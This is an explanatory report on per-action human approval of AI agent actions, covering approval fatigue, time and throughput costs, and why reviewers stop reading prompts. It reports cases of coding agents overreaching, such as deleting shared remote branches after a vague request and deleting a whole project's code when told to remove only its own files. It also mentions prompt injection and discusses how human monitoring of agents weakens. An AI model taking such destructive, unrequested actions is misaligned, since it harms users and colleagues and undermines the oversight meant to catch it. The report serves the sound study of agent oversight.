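# Approval fatigue and the economic pressure to remove human review of each AI agent action

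## What is per-action approval, and why do AI agents ask for it?

Per-action approval means that a person must approve each action an AI agent takes, or each action of a given kind, before the agent takes it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions using software tools. When an action needs approval, the software around the agent shows the person a request for that action, called an approval prompt, and the action goes ahead only if the person allows it. Per-action approval is common in agents that write and run code, and it also appears in agents that handle calendars, expenses and office paperwork.

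The weakness of per-action approval is the number of prompts it produces. People who answer a great many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, tend to look less closely at each one, which researchers and developers call approval fatigue. Each prompt also stops the work until somebody answers. An organisation that uses agents therefore has an incentive to loosen or drop the check, and it may do so before it knows whether that is safe.

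### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program around the model, the harness, turns that text into action. The harness gives the model descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a shell (the window in which programmers type commands to a computer). The model writes a request to use one of them. The harness may ask the user to approve the request before executing it, then returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that an agent works out for itself how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script, so nobody can check a list of its actions beforehand.

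Each such request is one action, whether it edits a file, runs a shell command, makes a payment or sends an email. Actions are easy to count, but their effects vary widely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and that one shell command can combine many small steps and carry much wider authority. They also explain that actions need more care than words because a chatbot's mistake is usually confined to its text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or cause an unintended transfer.

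### One prompt, step by step

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes several cases adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One involves Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase where programmers do separate pieces of work. A branch can exist on a programmer's own machine (a local branch) and on a server that the whole team shares (a remote branch). A user told the agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the remote branches, constructed a pattern to select the ones to remove, and issued a delete command.

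Under per-action approval, the model would receive the user's sentence and respond with a command that lists the branches. Listing changes nothing, so the harness would run it without a prompt. The model would then write the delete command, and the harness would check it against the user's rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that require a question, then rules that allow an action. If no rule covers the command, the harness stops and displays a prompt with a short description, the text of the command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and up to four answers: yes, yes and don't ask again for similar commands, yes and hand further reviewing to a second model, or no.

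The agent then waits for the user's answer. If the user approves, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model. If the user refuses and types a reason, the harness passes the reason to the model, which looks for another way. If the user refuses without a reason, the agent's turn ends. The harness enforces these rules, so nothing the model writes can grant it permission.

A careful reader of the prompt would notice that the command deletes branches on the shared server, which affects colleagues' work. The user asked only to "clean up" and may have meant only local branches. Anthropic gives similar reasons for blocking the command: the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

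Even a careful reader may not learn which branches will be deleted, because a command that selects them by pattern need not contain their names. Those are in the output of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as the new difficulty that agents add to the old ones of permission screens, since the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The sensible response here is probably to refuse and ask for the list. Other cases offer fewer clues. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine command to build a program, in which a malicious component silently reads the key that gives the user access to other machines. The prompt would show only the innocuous build command.

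The branch deletion is a case of overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Ordinary access control would not catch it, because the agent runs with the user's privileges and the user is presumably allowed to delete branches on the server. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Asking the user to approve an action is a crude way to find out whether they intended it.

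### Why developers put a person there

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, meaning it understands the goal but does things the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Somebody may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

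Public complaints support the more mundane reasons. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Model errors contributed to 168 of them. In 50, the model interpreted the task correctly but did more than it was asked to do; one user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Because people chose which cases to publish, the reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. They also suggest why developers have not relied on written instructions alone. In 56 reports the model failed to follow a user's instruction, and in half of those the instruction had dropped out of the model's working context during a long session.

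The idea of a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a system's operation, is older than language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the operator must prevent unintended harm, and to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the term has meant people whose responses help train the system. An agent's user takes on these jobs while also trying to get work done, and Mitchell and colleagues regard that double role as a central difficulty.

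Per-action approval also assumes that the user can judge the actions they are asked to approve. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic argues in *How we contain Claude across products* that this was workable only because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. It chose a different design for its general office work product, on the grounds that non-technical employees shouldn't be expected to evaluate shell code.

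### Yes or no, or an editable form

Approval can involve more than a yes or no. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers two tiers of approval in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an assistant that books time off. Under user confirmation, the agent pauses before a particular function and shows the employee the function's details, which the employee confirms or rejects. The assistant needs confirmation to book leave, because that changes a database, but not to check a leave balance.

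Under return of control, the agent prepares the request and the surrounding application carries it out. The employee first gets a form to edit, notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, and corrects the date before submitting. The application must then run its own checks, because an employee with five days of leave could change three days to a hundred after the agent has checked the balance. In the branch example, user confirmation would let the user refuse the deletion, while return of control could let them take branches that colleagues still need off the list. AWS acknowledges that return of control takes more work to build.

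### Three other points at which a person can check

A person can approve a plan before work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, which the user can edit, accept or send back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users most want to exercise judgement at this level, and that they reject 39% of plans. Reviewing a plan would have exposed the misunderstanding before any command existed if the plan had read "delete every branch on the server untouched for six months", but not if it had read "remove stale branches".

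Watching and interrupting is a looser form of supervision. The user turns on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, and steps in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approve roughly twice as often as new ones, and they also interrupt more. This approach suits long tasks that go wrong gradually. It would not have saved the branches, because a delete command can finish before anyone can interrupt it.

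The remaining option is to review the result afterwards. In one mode that Anthropic documents, the agent edits files without asking and the user reviews the changes later. If the files are under version control, a mistake found late is easy to undo because the old text is saved. Sending an email or leaking a password is harder to undo. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, the loss was at least partly permanent.

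Most practitioners seem to mix these methods. Those in the study by Salerno and colleagues set limits in advance, followed the agent's work as it happened or inspected it at the end, depending on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. Per-action approval adds a check at the last moment when refusing still helps, by showing a person the exact command.

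### Four rates

People arguing about approval often confuse four rates. The base rate is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops or flags. The approval rate is the share of all actions that the reviewer approves, harmful or not. Suppose an agent asks about 1,000 actions and 2 are harmful, which is a base rate of 0.2%. Three imaginary reviewers would score as follows.

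| | Flawless reviewer | Fallible reviewer | Reviewer who never reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless actions stopped, of 998 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Approval rate | 99.8% | 98.9% | 100% |

A flawless reviewer catches every harmful action and one who never reads catches none, yet their approval rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. So the approval rates Anthropic has published for Claude Code, 93% in March 2026 and 97% that August, cannot by themselves show that people have stopped reading. If harmful actions are as rare as in the table, even a reviewer who denies 3 prompts in 100 is mostly denying harmless actions, perhaps out of preference or a change of mind. The fallible reviewer in the table stopped 11 actions, 10 of which were harmless, and each of those 10 denials delayed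 the user.

### Approval fatigue and alert fatigue

Approval fatigue resembles an older problem called alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings when they see many and few matter. The standard example is a hospital computer that warns a doctor about a prescription as the doctor enters it. Dismissing the warning and continuing with the order is called an override. Research on alerts is relevant to agents because both kinds of fatigue come from long runs of interruptions that turn out not to matter.

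A clinical alert warns doctors about their own decision, and they already know the patient and the reason for the drug. A user who gets an approval prompt is judging a command that an AI agent chose. The user may not have followed the steps that led to it and has to work out its purpose first. Approving a prompt without reading it should therefore be riskier than dismissing an alert without reading it, though this is an inference from how the two work, not a measured result.

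Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, which both build agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their 2026 responses to a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its response, Microsoft argued for escalation, which means passing an action to a person only when a rule or model will not decide it alone, and wanted it kept for higher-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic had seen fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. It first added a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage, and later an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks each action. By late 2026 the automated reviewer was the built-in default for Claude Code sessions in a terminal, and most users who wanted to answer the prompts themselves had to choose that setting.

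## What does each approval cost in time, attention and throughput?

Reading and answering an approval prompt takes a few seconds, and the person then has to get back into their own work. The agent sits idle until the answer arrives. A person who is answering one agent also cannot answer another, which limits how many agents they can supervise. When replies come late, the idle time is much longer than the reading time, so an organisation that counts only the reading will badly underestimate the time lost to approvals.

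### Seconds spent deciding

Hospitals have good records of how long people take to respond to pop-ups. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) timed the 75 most common interruptive alerts at Duke University's health system over 17 months. These alerts block a clinician's work until the clinician responds, and most concerned missing data, paperwork or forgotten tasks. The researchers left out drug interaction warnings because they could not time them accurately.

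On the wards, clinicians saw 53,103 alerts a month and spent about 59 hours (3,524 minutes) on them, or 4.0 seconds per alert. Including the outpatient clinics, the monthly totals were 72,155 alerts and about 96 hours, or 4.8 seconds per alert. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, give a higher figure of 71 hours for the wards. That figure matches the combined hours multiplied by the wards' share of alerts, a calculation that overstates the time spent on the wards because alerts in the clinics took longer to close.

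Clinicians closed half of the ward alerts within about 2.4 seconds, which is less than the average time, and two thirds within 3 seconds. The median rose to 7.1 seconds when an alert required a typed answer or a menu choice.

This time was spread over 3,796 clinicians. The median clinician saw 12 alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them. Elias and colleagues therefore doubted that lost time causes alert fatigue and suspected the interruptions instead. But an agent that needs approval every 28 seconds (a figure explained below) produces 12 prompts in under six minutes.

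*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of approval time for AI agents. In one arm of its experiment, 34 people without a software background allowed or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. They spent an average of 142.1 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. The prompts were in plain language and named the recipient or the amount of money, so a shell command would probably take longer to review.

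Cutting the number of prompts saved proportionally less time. A second group of 44 people saw only 10 of the 18 actions, because an automated reviewer had let the rest through. They spent 120.0 seconds, or 12 seconds per prompt, so 44% fewer prompts saved only 16% of the time. This is probably because the reviewer had removed the easy cases, although differences between the two groups of people may also have played a part. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, which reduced the prompts to 10.9 on average. They took 128.8 seconds, including the time spent on the rules, and Yan could not establish that this was a real saving. The rules might save time over a longer day, since people write them only once.

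In all these cases the person can answer from what is on the screen. Looking further takes much longer. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 messages about medication risks in patients who had just left hospital. The messages sat in an inbox and did not interrupt anyone. In about a third of cases the doctor opened the patient's record, and the median time spent on that patient was 64 seconds (the mean was 106). When the doctor did not open the record, the median was 15 seconds. A programmer who asks an agent to list the branches it is about to delete is doing the same kind of extra check, which probably takes longer than 8 seconds.

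Postponing a decision doesn't necessarily save time either. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023) studied alerts that prompted staff in cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking and to discuss help with quitting. Per visit, staff spent 53 seconds completing the first alert and 52 seconds postponing it. The second took 50 seconds to complete and 67 to postpone. A postponed alert came back after ten minutes or when somebody reopened the patient's chart.

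### Getting back to one's own work

A person who approves an agent's actions is often trying to do other work, which each request interrupts. Psychologists call the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task the resumption lag. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, asked 12 students to program a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without interruptions.

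A second experiment, with 12 more students, used longer interruptions, up to 58 seconds. The lag grew more and more slowly as interruptions got longer, and began to level off when they lasted between 13 and 23 seconds. The fitted curve gives a lag of about 1.4 seconds after an 8-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one.

By this measure, interruptions add little more than a minute an hour, at an extra 0.6 seconds for each of 129 approvals. But people also lose their place, often without slowing down. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven small judgements in a fixed order, which the word UNRAVEL helped them remember. About every six steps, they had to type a short code before they could continue.

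Interrupting students to type four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, they did the wrong step in the sequence 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds and raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. The longer interruption slowed the next step by about a tenth, but the shorter one did not slow it. Students lost their place in the sequence but were no worse at the judgements themselves.

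Both interruptions were shorter than the 8 seconds that people spent on an agent's action in Yan's experiment. If a person's own work were as sensitive to order as the UNRAVEL task, 129 interruptions an hour, each raising the chance of a slip by 4 percentage points, would cause about five extra slips. Much office work is less sensitive to interruption, since a half-written document shows where its author stopped. The risk is greater with checklists and multi-step procedures, and Monk and colleagues note that US accident investigators have partly blamed plane crashes on interrupted preflight checks.

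Returning to the original task was also easy in the laboratory because it reappeared by itself, whereas people at a desk have to choose to go back. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks to study how they returned to interrupted tasks. After answering an alert, a person may move on to other messages and programs before going back, which the researchers call a chain of diversion. These employees received 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant message alerts an hour. An agent that asks for approval before every action can interrupt more than fifteen times as often as the two combined.

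### The agent waits

Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds to choose and carry out an action. Without review, it completes 180 actions an hour. If a person watches the screen and takes 8 seconds to approve each action, every cycle lasts 28 seconds and the agent completes about 129. If the person is busy and reaches each prompt two minutes late, the cycle lasts 148 seconds, and the agent completes about 24 actions and spends 86% of the hour waiting.

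The general formula is simple:

Actions per hour = 3,600 ÷ (working time + delay before the reply + deciding time), with all three in seconds.

When the delay is long, deciding faster hardly helps. Halving the late reviewer's deciding time from 8 seconds to 4 would raise the agent's output from 24 actions an hour to 25. Asking for approval less often helps much more. If only one action in ten needed approval, the agent could complete about 110 actions an hour with the same late reviewer.

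This arithmetic assumes constant times and an agent that can do nothing while it waits. The second assumption is reasonable for a single chain of dependent steps, but an agent that could work on another part of the job while waiting would lose less time.

The person can shorten the delay only by giving up more attention. To keep the agent at 129 actions an hour, they must be free every 28 seconds, which leaves 20-second fragments for anything else. If they want an uninterrupted half hour, they must let the agent stop. The ability to interrupt the agent at will does not solve this. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and six said that being able to take control still left them unsure when to look. One said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

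### How many agents can one person supervise?

While one agent works, its supervisor can answer others. In research on operators who control several robots, a standard estimate of how many robots one operator can keep busy is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again.

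Here the neglect time is 20 seconds and the interaction time is 8. While the first agent works alone for 20 seconds, the person has time for 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 other approvals. Adding the first agent gives 3.5. In practice the person can handle three agents, which take up 24 of every 28 seconds, and a fourth would create a queue.

The result depends heavily on how long each decision takes. In the table, the working time is still 20 seconds, every action needs approval, and the decision times come from the measurements above.

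| Deciding time | Where the figure comes from | Actions per hour, immediate reply | Actions per hour, reply two minutes late | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | Ward alerts, average (Elias and colleagues) | 150 | 25 | 6.0 |
| 8 s | Every action approved, average (Yan) | 129 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 12 s | Prompts left after automated review, average (Yan) | 113 | 24 | 2.7 |
| 64 s | Message and patient's record, median (Amroze and colleagues) | 43 | 18 | 1.3 |

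A supervisor who glances at each approval prompt can run six agents, while one who looks up the background can barely run one. Anyone under pressure to supervise more agents can therefore do so by looking less carefully, without changing any rule.

The last column is optimistic. It assumes that prompts arrive evenly spaced, although two agents will often need approval at once and one will have to wait. It also assumes that the supervisor loses no time switching between agents, has no other work and never takes a break. Adding Monk and colleagues' 0.6 seconds to each approval lowers the 3.5 figure to 3.3. The delay is probably longer for a supervisor, who has to recall what each of several agents was doing rather than find a button on a video recorder.

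Past the limit, adding agents does not increase output. A person who needs 8 seconds per decision can make at most 450 decisions an hour. Ten agents sharing that reviewer average 45 actions an hour each, a quarter of what they could do unsupervised. The limit rises quickly when fewer actions need approval. If one action in ten needs it, each agent runs for 200 seconds between prompts, and the formula gives a limit of 26 agents.

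### When checking saves time

Never asking for approval would be fastest for an agent that made no mistakes. But when an early mistake would spoil every later step, a check that catches it can save more time than it takes.

Zhou and colleagues used this basis to work out how often a person should check an agent's work. Unlike approval prompts, their checks look back over steps the agent has already taken. When the eight people in their first study found something wrong, they usually went through four stages. They confirmed whether the result matched what they wanted and, if it didn't, diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then corrected the agent by telling it what to do differently, and waited while it redid the work from that point.

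The model puts a time on each stage and looks for the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly condensed notation, the expected time to finish the task is:

T[*i*, *j*] = C + P · V(*j*) + Σ Q(*m*) · [D(*m*) + F(*m*) + R(*m*) + V(*m* − 1)], summed over *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*

C is the time the person needs to confirm the work at step *j*. P is the probability that the agent got every step since *i* right, which is the product of those steps' success rates. If they are all right, the remaining time is V(*j*), the expected time to finish from step *j* with the best choice of later checks.

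The sum covers the cases with an error. Q(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first to fail after step *i*. The person then spends D(*m*) inspecting the steps up to and including *m*, and F(*m*) explaining the correction. The agent spends R(*m*) redoing everything from *m* to *j*. The process then resumes from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right, because the redone steps may contain new errors. A computer solves the problem backwards from the end of the task, where a check always takes place, and records the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

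Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a task of five steps. The agent's chances of getting them right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. In their solution, a person who has verified step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Solving the published equation with these numbers gives checks only after steps 3 and 5, so the example is a better guide to the method than to exactly where the checks should go. Either way, the quickest schedule doesn't check every step.

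Simulations by Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion on longer tasks. For each of three tasks, they simulated 5,000 runs at every checking frequency, from about one check per task to a check at nearly every step. Total time followed a U shape because the agent had to redo long stretches of work when checks were few, and the person spent too long confirming correct steps when checks were many. The model's schedule was slightly faster than the best random schedule.

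The best number of checks depends mostly on how reliable the agent is. In a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less. The number of checks fell quickly above 80% reliability, and at 99% only the final check remained. When reliability varied within a task, the checks clustered around the steps where the agent was less reliable.

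Zhou and colleagues then tried the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The agent was simulated, with a fixed speed and mistakes prepared in advance. Each participant supervised it through online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with intermediate checks at the points the model chose and once with a single check at the end. With the intermediate checks, the average time per task fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

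Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle of the task, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because the person had only the latest few steps to consider.

These results are good evidence against checking an unreliable agent only at the end. They are weaker evidence about per-action approval, because no participant in the main experiment had to check every step; only the simulations covered that. Every run in the timed comparison also contained a mistake, and an intermediate check can only add time to a run without one. Zhou and colleagues set the agent's success rate at 87.5% to 93% per step so that it would complete only about a third of tasks correctly, in line with older benchmarks. As agents become more reliable than that, the fastest schedule has fewer checks.

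The model also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they look at it, but in 5 of 40 trials in the first study, participants failed to identify an error. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably worse but not plainly wrong. In the other three, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find the step that had caused it.

The model's largest omission is harm, because it counts only time. It treats a wrong step as the time needed to find it, explain it and do it again, and in the experiment redoing a step took 10 or 20 seconds. Nobody can reverse a permanent file deletion or an email to the wrong person that quickly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. This omission matters most for reliable agents. At 99% reliability per step, the quickest schedule for a 16-step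 task is a single check at the end, but about one run in seven will contain a mistake, and the person will find it only after the agent has acted.

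## Why do people stop reading what they approve?

Psychologists have documented four effects that could explain approval fatigue. Habituation is a weakening response to something seen many times. The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss a larger share of dangers when they are rare. The vigilance decrement is a loss of concentration during long periods of watching, and automation complacency is a failure to check a machine that has usually been right. Alternatively, people's attention may be fine, and they may skip prompts because reading them isn't worth the time.

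Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies.

| Explanation | What should bring scrutiny back |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Changing how the prompt looks |
| Low-prevalence effect | Making dangers less rare, for example by planting tests; even fresh reviewers miss rare ones |
| Vigilance decrement | A break |
| Automation complacency | Less competing work, or a visible failure by the agent |
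| Reasonable inattention | Higher stakes or a real rise in risk; breaks and redesigns should make no difference |

### Seeing the same screen again

Security warnings, like approval prompts, interrupt people, demand a decision and look much the same every time. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned the brains of people looking at such warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that.

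Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the effect over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a red background, a symbol, or an animation that made the box jiggle or grow. The average number of times people's eyes came to rest on an image, measured by an eye tracker, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The decline was slower for the warnings that changed. The researchers also mixed in new images each day, which helped them separate habituation from ordinary tiredness.

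People can look less and still decide well, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field test. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day, and about a third included a forbidden permission.

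At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same screen design refused 55%, and those who saw a changing design refused 76%. In the study's statistical model, each additional screen lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one.

This is strong evidence that habituation matters for approval prompts, whose box and wording stay the same while the command inside them changes. Rarity and overload are unlikely to explain the decline, because a third of the screens were risky and people saw only five a day. But changing the design only slowed the decline, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes too.

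### Dangers that rarely come up

Radiologists and airport screeners look for things that are almost never there. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people in laboratory searches missed more targets when targets were rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises later research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common.

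Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for this. A reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and their criterion (c) is how much evidence they need before they object. Both can be calculated from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a catch rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. Suppose they start to demand more evidence before flagging an action, and the two rates fall to 50% and 2.3%. Their sensitivity is still 2, so they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, but their criterion has risen to 1 and they now let half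 of the harmful actions through.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets became rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Users of agents get a rough version of that feedback, because they approve a command and usually see nothing go wrong.

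*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested whether people miss more email attacks when attacks are rare. In simulated office work, each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%. The sample was small (33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky), and a participant in the 1% group would have seen only three attacks. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox" because people get worse at spotting the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. An agent that rarely does anything harmful would create the same problem for the person approving its actions.

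The loss might even cancel out the gain in safety. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game about screening baggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 bags contain an illegal item and players miss 8% of those items, or 80. If only 150 bags contained one and players missed 73%, they would miss about 110. This is only a rough illustration, because it applies each group's average to items at the group's boundary, and some rare items may have been harder to see anyway.

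People may miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

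Dewis and colleagues still believe rarity has some effect of its own, because their evidence was not decisive and two decades of research suggest that it does. Their participants also received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts less without it. People who do get feedback might miss rare targets even when concentrating.

Some obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included pairing up searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. Making users wait before they can press "allow" may therefore do little to help them catch rare dangers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports better results from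 planting test targets throughout the task and giving feedback on them, but the benefit depended on how often the tests included the same kind of target.

### Tired watchers and trusted machines

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for up to two hours. The pointer moved in regular steps, and they had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Later researchers called this decline the vigilance decrement.

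*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen, unlike the signals in Mackworth's clock experiment, so the vigilance decrement better describes someone watching an auto-approved agent's actions scroll past than someone answering prompts.

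Habituation and the vigilance decrement both ease with rest, so recovery after a break would not show which one was the problem. In both experiments by Vance and colleagues, people's response to warnings partly recovered after a day without them. The pace of the decline is more informative, because habituation built up at five screens a day, which takes little concentration, while the vigilance decrement needs a long stretch of watching. When the catch rate falls over a single coding session, either could be responsible.

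Automation complacency depends on the machine's track record and on what else the person has to do. In a 2010 research review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. If complacency causes approval fatigue, a busy user should examine a prompt less closely than an idle one, even if both are rested and neither has seen the prompt before. Users should also become more careful after seeing the agent make a mistake.

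Developers who use agents seem to rely on signs that things are probably fine. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. One shortcut they found was treating test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. They concluded that developers choose efficient over perfect oversight. The interviews cannot measure how many mistakes got through as a result.

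### Is clicking through reasonable?

Those developers may simply be spending their time well. Reading a prompt is worth the effort when:

base rate × improvement in catch rate × cost of the harm > cost of reading

Suppose 0.2% of actions are harmful, and a user catches half of those by reading the prompts and none without reading. Suppose also that reading a prompt takes 8 seconds, the average time per action in Yan's experiment. The user would have to read 1,000 prompts to stop one harmful action, which would take about two and a quarter hours. They are right not to read if a typical harmful action takes an hour to repair, but they should read every prompt if one could wipe out a customer database.

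Ignoring things is also generally useful. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as a survival mechanism that saves energy by filtering out irrelevant information. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe thought the low-prevalence effect was probably adaptive in most circumstances, though perhaps not in medical screening.

A decline in reading does not by itself show fatigue, because new users could be reading less as they learn how rarely a prompt matters. A fair test would tell them at the start how often prompts matter and what they could lose. If they were making a sensible choice, their scrutiny should then stay steady through the session, increase when an action could do more damage, and not depend on the colour of the prompt box. If they were fatigued, their scrutiny would fall even though the risk had not changed, and they would approve actions they would have stopped at the start. Hospital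 researchers have tried to separate a similar pair of causes in clinicians, overload and desensitisation to repeated alerts.

The field test by Vance and colleagues partly answers this question. Both groups of students faced the same risks, but by the end the group with the changing screen refused 21 percentage points more of the risky apps. A calculation of costs and benefits cannot explain that gap, though it might explain why that group's own refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who installed a "risky" one came to no harm and may have decided that the danger was not serious.

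Approving a command without reading it can be reasonable for the user and still be bad for other people. The user saves a few seconds, but if the command deletes shared branches, colleagues may lose their work.

### Losing the skill to judge

Attention can partly recover by the next morning, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to monitor it and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did, but they now get less practice.

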